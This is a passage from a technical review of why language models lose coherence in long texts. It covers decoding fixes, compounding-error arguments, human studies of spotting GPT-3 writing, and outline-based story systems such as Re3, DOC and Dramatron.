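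Penalizing single tokens is crude, because a story has to repeat its characters' names. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) also points out that the penalty can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. Removing loops does not make a text coherent. In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the ordinary model continued a passage about an apparent air crash by repeating "We're going to crash". The retrained model avoided the loop but moved on to an admiral ordering battlecruisers to turn away.

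### Giving distant text more weight

Coherence boosting targets drift directly. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, run the same model twice at each step, once with the full text and once with only the last few tokens. They then combine the two sets of probabilities:

p(w) ∝ p_full(w)^(1+a) × p_short(w)^(−a)

The second factor lowers the probability of words that the recent text alone would suggest, and the value of a controls how much. In the paper's example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and is later asked her name. A small dialogue model based on GPT-2 gave "Natasha" a probability of 1.7% when given the whole conversation and 0.0042% when given only the recent words. With a = 0.5, the formula multiplies the 1.7% by the square root of 1.7/0.0042, which is about 20. After rescaling, "Natasha" had a probability of 20.5% and was the most likely word.

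On LAMBADA's last-word test, boosting made the smallest GPT-2 more accurate than an unboosted GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Some of this gain may come from the test's format, because boosting can also make words such as "the" less likely, much as the word filter did for GPT-2. Larger models needed less boosting, which suggests that they already made better use of distant text. The best setting fell from 0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 for the largest GPT-3.

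For longer passages, Whitammer and colleagues counted tokens that GPT-2 could predict from the full text but not from the last 20 tokens. These made up 4.03% of human text and 3.62% of text from nucleus sampling. Boosting raised the share in generated text to 3.95%, but some improvement was almost guaranteed because boosting exaggerates the same difference that the measure depends on. In dialogue, strong boosting also produced more ungrammatical replies and invented words.

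### Whether errors must compound

Suppose each sentence has an independent 1% chance of contradicting the text before it. The chance that a 100-sentence text contains no contradiction is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For 500 sentences it is less than 1%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general argument on a slide for a seminar at New York University. He put the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct at (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the error rate per token, "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

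Even if the formula is right, it sets no fixed limit on length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to find how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the number is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate per step. This gives 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete.

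Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. None of these holds reliably, so long texts can be better or worse than the formula predicts.

After making an error, a model may make further errors that support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether 9,677 is prime. GPT-4 said no and justified this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers presented such claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could have avoided these later mistakes but made them because they fit the first one. The questions were designed to provoke this, so the percentages are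 weak evidence about ordinary writing.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect more directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked for a running total as they named one word after another. By replacing some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, they could separate the effect of errors from that of length. Accuracy on the 100th turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for such cases, in which the error rate at step t is

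qₜ ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t−1)

where q is the rate without earlier errors and c is their influence. With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the rate reaches about 7% by step 100. Nobody has fitted these constants to real text.

Even when a model builds on its errors, the share of error-free texts can stay the same or rise. If the risk of a first contradiction stays at 1% per sentence, 37% of 100-sentence texts still contain none, but the others contain more contradictions than the formula predicts. If contradictions instead average one per 100 sentences but always come in groups of four, a group starts in only 0.25% of sentences, so about 78% of texts contain none.

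Models can also recover from errors. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared how well a Transformer continued real Wikipedia text and text it had written itself. If errors accumulated, its own text should have led to worse continuations, and the gap should have grown with length. The gap was around 1% or less on most measures and did not grow noticeably between 20 and 60 tokens. Even when given shuffled text, the model soon wrote fairly good sentences. However, these measures mostly compare wording, so they would not detect a character's profession changing two pages later.

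Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors matter mainly at a few key tokens. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant text. A 2,000-token story would have about 180 of these key tokens, and with a 1% chance of error at each, about 16% of such stories would have no error at a key token. If errors at all 2,000 tokens counted, almost no stories would be free of them. But the share of stories with no error at a key token still falls exponentially with length unless key tokens become rarer as the text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that they do but don't measure it, and this may not hold for a novel that keeps adding characters.

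The main disagreement is over whether a model can recover from its errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defends the claim that errors compound by assuming that later tokens never undo an error. If a model instead had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance at each step of getting back on track, it would be on track about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), however long the text. Such recovery is plausible for a proof or program that the model can check and rewrite. But in a story written once from start to finish, a contradiction remains in the text even if every later sentence is consistent.

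### Repetition and drift in current models

Loops are now uncommon in ordinary chat models but have returned in models that write out long reasoning. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues found little looping in several models trained to follow instructions. They cite earlier work that attributes the improvement to larger models and better training data. Holtzman and colleagues had doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, and the improvement doesn't show whether they were right, because the training changed too.

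The same study gave open reasoning models problems from a school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. Most models looped more on hard problems. Pipis and colleagues explain looping with a simple case in which the training examples take a useful next step 70% of the time and restate something 30% of the time. A model that cannot distinguish the useful step from four others gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Restating, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A higher temperature removed most loops, but the smaller models' answers stayed much longer than necessary.

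More recent models still sometimes get stuck in loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, often long repeated phrases, in 6.8% of answers to nearly empty prompts. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Lowering the probability of every word already used can help, but *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a strong penalty of this kind turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

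Models also still build on earlier mistakes. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), one earlier mistake in a conversation lowered models' accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. In seven open models, more than three-quarters of the wrong answers to multiple-choice science questions repeated a mistake already in the conversation.

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, the effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that training for correct answers makes a model less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another possible reason is that the model reasons at each turn without access to its reasoning from earlier turns. In a related test, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while large models answering without reasoning could add no more than six. Errors therefore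 need not accumulate as fast as the simplest version of the argument implies, though this may not apply to stories, which lack the single right answer that a running total has at every step.

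## What readers noticed in machine-written passages

*Better language models and their implications* (2019), an early account of GPT-2's writing by its developer, OpenAI, describes samples that feel close to human quality and stay coherent for a page or more. It also lists faults, including repetition, unnatural changes of topic and mistakes about the physical world, such as fires burning under water.

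Getting a good sample from GPT-2 usually took a few tries. The model wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Its coherence, like factual recall, depended on how familiar the subject was. In May 2019, OpenAI said that a version with 345 million parameters produced coherent text less easily than the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

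OpenAI chose its published samples by hand, although it thought they were fairly representative. It did not define a reasonable sample, so its 50% figure is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

### Telling GPT-3's news articles from real ones

In a more careful test of GPT-3's writing, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI took 25 titles and subtitles from the news site newser.com, whose articles averaged 215 words. Models of eight sizes then wrote an article of about 200 words for each title. The prompt also contained three real news articles, because without them GPT-3 often treated the opening sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones.

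For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz that mixed real and generated articles. They said whether a human or a machine was more likely to have written each article, or that they didn't know. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers gave another group articles from a deliberately bad control model, which wrote without the title or examples and with extra randomness. The table shows the percentage of right answers, leaving out "I don't know". Guessing would score 50%.

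| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million (bad control) | 86 | 83–90 | 3.6 |
| 125 million | 76 | 72–80 | 4.9 |
| 350 million | 61 | 58–65 | 6.0 |
| 760 million | 68 | 64–72 | 8.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 62 | 59–65 | 7.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 62 | 58–65 | 7.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 60 | 56–63 | 6.2 |
| 13 billion | 55 | 52–58 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 52 | 49–54 | 7.8 |

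Readers' accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew, and for the largest model it was barely distinguishable from guessing. They spent more time on each article as the models got larger, so they were not simply giving up.

Readers' accuracy varied widely between articles. They had the most trouble with GPT-3's report on a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12% of those who gave an opinion recognised as machine-written. The article reads smoothly, but it says that the church had split before, in 1968, when a tenth of its members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. That church actually merged with the Methodists that year. The easiest article to recognise was about Joaquin Phoenix's promise to wear the same tuxedo to every awards event. In it, the television presenter Megyn Kelly tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind. Even so, only 61% of readers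 identified it as machine-written.

Earlier research had found that people recognise generated text more easily when the passage is longer. Brown and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 12 Reuters world news articles averaging 569 words and GPT-3 articles averaging 498 words. Accuracy was 88% for the bad control and again 52% for GPT-3 (confidence interval 48% to 57%). This is good evidence that GPT-3 could write a page of news that ordinary readers would accept as human, at least when it had a headline and examples to follow.

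The researchers themselves still saw faults in GPT-3's writing. They report that it sometimes

- repeated the same point in different words across a document,
- contradicted itself,
- inserted sentences or paragraphs that did not follow,
- lost coherence over sufficiently long passages.

They do not say at what length coherence began to fail. The list is compatible with the quiz results because they also note that repetition, non sequiturs and odd phrasing were often too subtle for readers to notice.

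### Untrained and trained readers

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, examined what readers based their decisions on. They collected 50 human texts in each of three genres (stories, local news and recipes) and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 each write 50 more per genre. They cut each text off after the sentence that took it past 100 words. They hired 780 readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each reader rated five texts, some written by people and some by one of the two models.

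Readers correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a passage 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Judging from the detailed scores, readers called 36% of GPT-3's stories machine-written and about 40% of the human ones. They still chose "definitely" in about half of their answers.

The researchers analysed 150 of the readers' explanations for texts in the GPT-3 groups. Nearly half of the points concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and a quarter concerned content. Readers drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some treating spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. One reader of a GPT-3 story thought a machine would not understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

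Clark and colleagues tried three short kinds of training on 1,170 new readers, all with GPT-3's texts.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52 |
| Three practice texts with answers and explanations | 55 |
| Three pairs of human and machine texts, with explanations | 53 |

Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant improvement, and it was not significant within any single genre. They also changed what readers paid attention to, as the share of comments about content doubled to 50%. A few minutes of training therefore improved how people read but did not make them much better at the task. More thorough training may work better. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trained readers recognised text from a version of GPT-2 in 71.4% of cases, although differences in method prevent a direct comparison.

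### Marking errors by type

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) presents Scarecrow, a scheme in which readers highlight each problem in a paragraph, choose its type and explain it. This shows what is wrong with a text, which asking who wrote it does not. Each paragraph was 80 to 145 tokens long and continued the first sentence of a news article. Some paragraphs came from the real articles, and the others were generated by GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2, and Grover, a model the size of the largest GPT-2 but trained on news.

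Workers had to pass a paid training course and test before taking part. Ten of them marked each paragraph without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs. The researchers used the same decoding settings for all models and measured the share of tokens that each type of error covered.

| Error type | Example | Trend with model size |
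|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | drawing a map of cheese toast on the toast | fell |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan | fell |
| Commonsense | a dress made at a spa | fell |
| Off-prompt | a text about dogs turns to the dentist | levelled off at GPT-3 |
| Grammar and usage | "emoticons" for "emotions" | levelled off at GPT-3 |
| Bad math | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | levelled off at GPT-3 |
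| Self-contradiction | job cuts planned, but no cut in staff hours | rose in some larger models |
| Redundant | "poor service or service that is bad" | rose in some larger models |

Larger models wrote text that made more sense from one phrase to the next, but they did not stay on topic much better or contradict themselves less. The smallest GPT-2 model was among those with the fewest self-contradictions. Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was so incoherent that it rarely contained a clear claim for later text to contradict, so contradictions can increase as writing improves.

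The smallest GPT-2 model repeated words, as in dogs that "are starting to start", while GPT-3 repeated ideas. One GPT-3 paragraph repeated the advice to think about the task and not about productivity several times in slightly different words. GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as smaller models, but each repetition covered more text, so whether repetition increased with model size depends on whether researchers count errors or tokens.

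The encyclopedic category covers only claims that a reader already knew to be wrong. Claims that a reader would have had to look up went into a separate category, "needs Google", which did not count as an error. Human articles had the most claims of this kind because real news is full of specific names and dates. The fall in encyclopedic errors shows that GPT-3 made fewer obvious mistakes, but not that more of its claims were true.

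The decoding rule made a large difference to the errors readers marked. GPT-3 went off the subject more often when sampling was more random, and repeated itself when it was less random. It made more errors with greedy decoding than the largest GPT-2 did. Adding a penalty for words it had already used reduced the number of marked errors to about the level of the human articles.

That apparent tie was misleading. One of the researchers checked 80 of the marked errors from this version of GPT-3 and 80 from human articles, ten of each type. After weighting the results by how common each type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were real, compared with 9% in the human text. If both texts had equal numbers of marks, GPT-3's would contain about five times as many real errors. The ratio is uncertain because it depends on one person's judgement of a small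 sample. The check also shows that readers who expect errors will mark some that aren't real, even in good writing.

Readers also miss errors. On average, a single worker marked only 9% of the text that any of the other nine had labelled as self-contradictory, and 35% of what any of them had labelled as redundant. Some of the other workers' marks were mistaken, which lowers these figures, but contradictions are evidently easy to overlook even in one paragraph. A person who reads a text once for a quiz will probably catch even fewer.

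### Weaknesses of reader studies

Paid online readers have little reason to read closely. Clark and colleagues paid readers $1.25 to judge five texts. Across their experiments, they rejected the work of 18.6% of participants for reasons such as vague or copied explanations. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a finding that 39% of papers used only one to five judges. It adds that some researchers had turned to English teachers or readers trained in person to distinguish human from generated text.

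*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on stories, poems and similar text, and found that the vast majority did not report crucial details of how they used online workers. In the paper's own experiments, workers' ratings improved when they saw a human text beside the model's, which gave them a standard for comparison.

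A more specific task also helps raters agree. For *COHESENTIA*, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) corrected the grammar and punctuation of 500 short stories by versions of GPT-3 by hand, then asked trained raters to judge them. The raters scored each story once as a whole and once after going through it sentence by sentence. Agreement was 0.66 with the first method and 0.86 with the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In Clark and colleagues' study, agreement was close to zero on the same measure, which may be due as much to asking readers to guess the author as to the readers themselves.

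Maimon and Tsarfaty also separated three parts of coherence: links between sentences, consistency, and relevance to the topic. Stories with more broken links tended to get lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation was weaker for inconsistencies (−0.63) and irrelevant sentences (−0.44). The researchers conclude that raters give more weight to form than to content. But broken links were also the most common problem, which could account for part of the difference.

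The short length of the texts is a more serious limitation for judging long-range coherence. Most texts in these studies were between one and a few paragraphs long, and even GPT-3's longer news articles averaged 498 words, so they could hardly reveal contradictions that appear pages apart, such as a change in a character's profession. Dou and colleagues kept to one paragraph partly because longer texts are hard to mark and would introduce new kinds of error. None of the results applies to stories of thousands of words, which had to be generated by other methods.

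Genre also affects the results. A headline sets an article's topic, and a list of ingredients largely determines a recipe. Stories leave more freedom, but the human stories in Clark and colleagues' test were unfiltered Reddit posts that began with "Once upon a time", so GPT-3 did not have to match a professional author. Even within the news, Dou and colleagues found more errors in GPT-3's paragraphs on technology and health than in those on style and art.

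Passing as human is different from being coherent or true. The Methodist article passed as human and was mostly coherent, but it got the church's history wrong. A badly organised human text can make a model's text harder to pick out. Text that fools people may still be easy for a program to detect. According to *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of detection methods, automatic detectors more easily recognise text that people rate more highly. Clark and colleagues recommend testing whether generated text is useful, for instance as advice, instead of whether it seems human.

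### Human and model stories in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies measure particular features of a story. *Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared stories that people and five models wrote about the same 60 series of pictures. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, neither of which was among the strongest by late 2026. Programs scored each story on five measures, with higher scores meant to indicate greater coherence.

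| Measure | People | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the same few people and things | 0.77 | 0.58–0.73 |
| Variety of links between neighbouring parts | 0.46 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Changes of topic between parts | 0.43 | 0.26–0.38 |
| Keeping characters present through the story | 0.39 | 0.08–0.38 |
| Matching characters in the text to the pictures | 0.45 | 0.15–0.58 |
| Average of all five | 0.50 | 0.32–0.46 |

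People scored highest on every measure except how well the story matched the pictures, where four models equalled or beat them. Some of the gaps were small, and the best model kept its characters present almost as well as people did. Human stories also had a larger share of causal links between their parts, while most models relied more on one event following another.

The average is a doubtful measure of coherence because two of its five parts reward variety, and a story that changes topic more often is not necessarily easier to follow. Length may also have affected the comparison. The human stories averaged 76 words and the models' 177, and the first measure falls as a story mentions more separate people and things, as longer stories tend to do. But in a second round with more detailed instructions, the lengths were closer, averaging 165 words for people and 203 for the models. People still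 scored higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the models, according to Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*.

Paid writers may now use chatbots, so some of the human stories may be partly machine-written. The study's code page, *coherence driven humans*, describes a check with an AI detector that excluded every picture series with a suspect story, leaving 54 of the 60 series.

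In *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative*, Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues (2025) found that people move back and forth between several characters and objects in varied ways, while models are less able to keep track of such mixed references. The study used short stories about pictures, but a long story with many characters requires a similar ability.

The clearest difference was in predictability. Lappin reports perplexity scores for the first-round stories from three of the models. Each model scored the human stories and those by the other models.

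| Model measuring perplexity | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.58 | 3.12–4.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.98 | 1.83–18.04 |
| InternVL3 | 11.44 | 2.41–5.93 |

Human stories were less predictable in every comparison, including the second round. Holtzman and colleagues had seen the same with GPT-2 when its decoding rule favoured probable words. The models used to measure predictability were probably trained similarly to those that wrote the stories, which may have made the machine-written stories easier to predict and exaggerated the gap. Lappin, who also took part in the 2026 picture study, suggests the results may support the intuition that human writing is more original and reflects deeper understanding. Perplexity alone can't establish that, because random words are also hard to predict.

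Stories can also be predictable in rhythm. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and a smaller Qwen model continue human stories and stand-up comedy routines. In their comedy example, the Qwen model put a punchline in nearly every segment, while the comedian alternated between setups and punchlines. Training a model directly on human texts sometimes made its rhythm more human, but reduced coherence by up to 30%. The researchers instead trained a small model to predict how funny or suspenseful the next segment should be, and had the larger model write to that target. This brought the rhythm 12% to 35% closer to that of human texts and mostly preserved coherence.

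Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge suspense and humour instead of asking people to compare the finished texts, because readers disagreed so much that reliable results would have needed too many ratings. In an earlier check, the model's scores broadly agreed with those of ten readers, but differences of less than 10 points on its 100-point scale meant little.

Language models' ratings of coherence can be unreliable. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) compares models' ratings of coherent and incoherent stories. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the two groups almost the same average rating, 6.24 for coherent stories and 6.01 for incoherent ones. The 70-billion-parameter version separated them much better, averaging 6.43 and 4.68.

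## How outlines and repeated prompting produced longer stories

To write a story longer than GPT-3's window of about 1,500 words, a program has to call the model many times and select what to include in each prompt. A prompt with only the latest pages would omit the premise and the planned ending. An outline can include both and is much shorter than the story. Twenty scenes summarised in 40 words each take up 800 words, which fit in the window however long the scenes are. Researchers therefore stored the plan and the main facts outside the window and had a program copy the relevant parts into each new prompt.

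### A premise before the story

Researchers were splitting the writing into steps before they tried stories of this length. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected 303,358 stories from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where some users post premises and others write stories to fit them. The premises averaged 28 words and the stories 734. One network learned to write premises and another to turn a premise into a story.

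The story network tended to ignore the premise, because the next word is much easier to predict from the words just before it than from the premise. Fan and colleagues therefore froze the trained network and trained a second one on top of it. The first already supplied grammar and common words, so the second could learn how the story related to the premise. This change improved people's accuracy by 7% when they matched three stories with their three premises.

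In a blind test of 400 pairs of stories with five judges per pair, judges preferred the two-step stories 67% of the time over those from a model that wrote without a premise. The two-step system's story-writing model also had about twice as many parameters, which may explain some of the preference. The test stories were only 150 words long, so the result is weak evidence about long plots. Fan and colleagues found that the stories were often repetitive and that many generated premises began with "the man".

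A follow-up, *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation* (2019), compared other steps between premise and story, including a summary, a list of keywords and a compressed version of the story.

### Key words first

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models*, generated text in stages. They scored words as more informative if they were frequent in a few documents and rare in the rest. The first stage writes only the most informative words, each later stage adds less informative ones, and the last completes the text. In the four-stage version, the first three stages cover about 15%, 20% and 25% of the content. Each stage uses its own copy of BART, fine-tuned on 1,000 documents. The researchers replaced some phrases in the training inputs with random ones so that each stage would learn to handle mistakes from the one before.

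In one example, the first stage produced words such as "beckham", "liverpool" and "chelsea", and the second added "transfer" and "acquisition". The last stage turned them into a news story about an England striker called Ashley Beckham joining Newcastle United. The story stays on topic, but its facts make little sense. Beckham is player of the season although he hasn't started a match, and one of the two people ahead of him on England's list of goalscorers is the team's manager.

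Tan and colleagues tested the method on CNN news articles and WritingPrompts stories of up to 1,024 tokens, but collected human ratings only for the news. Three university students rated 50 articles from each system.

| System | Coherence of the article (1–5) | Sentences that fit the earlier text (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, one stage | 2.95 | 70.3 | 4.59 |
| Smallest GPT-2, one stage | 3.41 | 74.7 | 4.42 |
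| BART, summary first | 3.37 | 76.2 | 4.39 |
| BART, four stages | 3.83 | 86.2 | 4.46 |

Three raters judged the four-stage articles clearly more coherent than the others and about as fluent, but the panel was small and its members agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52). Another experiment suggests that the plan matters a lot. When the researchers gave a two-stage version key words from real articles, a measure of distance from human text fell from 39.9 to 30.2. Human articles scored 25.6, so the real key words closed about two-thirds of the gap. However, they also revealed about a quarter of each article's content.

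### Re3

A text of 1,024 tokens still fits in GPT-2's window. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Re3*, used GPT-3 to write stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words while limiting its context to 1,024 tokens, about a third of a story. Their system works in six steps:

1. **Premise.** A version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions writes a short premise.
2. **Setting and characters.** The same model adds a one-sentence setting and up to three characters, each with a description.
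3. **Outline.** It writes an outline with three numbered points.
4. **Drafting.** The original GPT-3 writes four passages of 256 tokens for each point. For every passage, the program builds a new prompt. This contains the descriptions most relevant to the latest events, the outline points already covered, a summary of recent passages, the current outline point and the whole of the previous passage.
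5. **Reranking.** GPT-3 writes several versions of each passage. Two smaller models score how well each version follows from the story so far and how well it matches the outline, and the program keeps the best one. Simple rules reject versions that repeat parts of the prompt or slip into the first person.
6. **Editing.** The program keeps a list of facts about each character, such as age and occupation. If a new passage contradicts the list, GPT-3 rewrites the detail.

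The list in the last step reduces the number of comparisons. A story of 150 sentences contains about 11,000 pairs of sentences, and checking them all would produce many false alarms.

The researchers compared Re3 with a simpler method in which GPT-3 repeatedly continued the most recent text. They used 100 premises, and three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of stories. The workers found a coherent plot in 60.0% of Re3's stories and 45.7% of the others. They judged 64.0% of Re3's stories faithful to the premise, compared with 44.0% of the others. They also found more of Re3's stories interesting (54.3% against 45.0%), but that difference was not statistically significant. When the simpler method's prompt grew too long, the beginning was cut, which apparently removed the premise, so Re3 was almost certain to do better on faithfulness.

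Yang and colleagues then removed one step at a time. The table shows the percentage of stories that workers approved without and with each step.

| Step removed | Coherent plot, without / with | Faithful to premise, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 46.7 / 63.3 | 50.7 / 63.7 |
| Reranking | 42.3 / 56.0 | 42.7 / 63.3 |
| Editing | 60.3 / 57.3 | 59.3 / 59.3 |

Choosing among several versions mattered about as much as having a plan, while editing made no measurable difference. One reason is that the program was poor at detecting contradictions. In a separate test, it rated a contradictory example as more likely to contain a contradiction than a consistent one only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

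### DOC's more detailed outlines

A three-point outline leaves the model to invent most of the plot while drafting. In *DOC*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) split each point into smaller events and then split those again, recording the setting and characters for each event. Their stories averaged about 3,500 words.

A detailed outline is also harder to follow, so the researchers added a controller, a small model that estimates whether the passage so far matches the current event. It raises the probability of tokens that keep the passage on that event. Its influence starts at zero for each event and grows until the story has covered it, because constant strong control makes the text narrow and repetitive. The researchers trained the controller to detect drift by using passages that start on the right event and then switch to text from elsewhere in the same story.

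Three paid annotators compared passages of 1,000 to 1,500 words from 20 stories with passages from Re3. Both systems generated their drafts with OPT, an open model the same size as GPT-3.

| Judgement | Re3 (%) | DOC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent plot | 45.1 | 67.6 |
| Faithful to the outline | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Interesting | 39.4 | 60.1 |

These are large gains, but the annotators compared passages rather than whole stories, so they could not judge whether a story's ending fitted its beginning. DOC also followed the details of its plans only loosely. With the controller, 58.5% of the smallest planned events took place in or next to the passage meant for them, compared with 37.8% without it.

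### Dramatron

Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022), in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, applied layered writing to drama. Their system, Dramatron, uses Chinchilla and can produce a script of tens of thousands of words. A person supplies the log line, a sentence or two describing the central conflict, and the system adds the rest in layers:

- **Title and characters.** The model writes these from the log line, with a description of each character.
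- **Plot.** From the log line and characters, it writes a list of scenes. Each entry gives a location, the scene's place in the story (such as the climax) and a summary of what happens.
- **Locations.** It describes each place named in the plot.
- **Dialogue.** It writes each scene from the log line, the relevant descriptions and the scene summaries.

Each prompt contains worked examples based on either the Greek tragedy *Medea* or science-fiction films. The user can edit the result of any step or ask for another version before going on.

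Fifteen theatre and film professionals each wrote with Dramatron in sessions of about two hours. Most liked seeing the structure of a story before its dialogue, and all 15 found the system useful for inspiration. Several thought an edited script could go on stage. Of the 13 who completed a survey, 12 said Dramatron's responses had surprised them and 11 found it helpful, but only six were proud of the final script. More than half did not feel that the script was theirs.

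Participants' main complaint about the dialogue was that characters stated exactly what they wanted and left nothing for an audience to infer. They also noticed that the female characters often existed only in relation to other people. Some playwrights, who start from a theme and may discover what a play is about only after finishing it, objected to the order of the steps. They thought the method would suit formulaic television better.

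A theatre company performed five of the scripts at the Edmonton Fringe festival in August 2022. Both published reviews were favourable, and one critic thought the flat dialogue suited the actors' deadpan style. But the director had edited the scripts, and the actors read only the first half of each before improvising the ending, so the reviews cannot show whether Dramatron could finish a plot. Mirowski and colleagues didn't compare its scripts with ones Chinchilla wrote without the layers, and their evidence that the layers improve coherence comes from interviews.

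### Faults that remained at the end of 2022

Characters still changed identity. One Re3 premise sends a student called Shannon back to the 19th century, where the outline has her fall in love with a man called Jaxon. The story instead opens in the present, with Shannon's friend Hannah recalling how she accepted Jaxon's proposal. The outline helps later passages return to the planned plot, but the proposal stays in the text. DOC sometimes changed a character's name or gender, and a mistake in its outline could cause more mistakes throughout the draft. Dramatron wrote each scene without access to the previous scene's dialogue, so a character could seem unaware of a conversation that had just happened.

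The plots were also thin. One premise was about a woman who discovers that she is a millionaire and feels guilty about it. Re3's outline adds almost nothing to this, since she learns that she is a millionaire, gets used to luxury and deals with her guilt. One of Dramatron's users complained that its stories did not finish and that its characters' journeys were incomplete. Yang and colleagues list pacing and foreshadowing among the problems that neither Re3 nor DOC addressed.

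Good results still depended on people choosing and cutting text. Mirowski and colleagues write that the standard way to produce a long text at the time was for a person to pick the best of several continuations at each step. Dramatron could run without this help, but eight of its users mostly deleted material, and the director of the Edmonton plays sometimes generated three or four scripts and combined the best parts.

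### Writing a whole novel

By 2026 the strongest models could write a story of about 10,000 words in a single response. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and had OpenAI's o4-mini list the contradictions, quoting the text as evidence. GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and had 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistakes about factual details and the order of events were the most common. SuperWriter and DOME, two systems that write in several steps, had higher error rates of 0.67 and 1.03, although they may have used weaker models. A strong model may therefore not need an external outline to keep a story of this length consistent.

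*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that most models' output falls short when a prompt asks for much more than 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore still prompt for long fiction in parts. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used chapter-by-chapter prompts to collect 8,000 stories, and *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) generated novels in segments from an outline and a running summary.

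A running summary has a weakness, because the model rewrites it after every chapter and can drop or alter a detail that matters later. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, replaced it with a structured record in a system called NSTAgent. The record has three parts:

- the current state of each character, including location, goals, knowledge and possessions,
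- past events that the outline does not mention but that could affect the plot,
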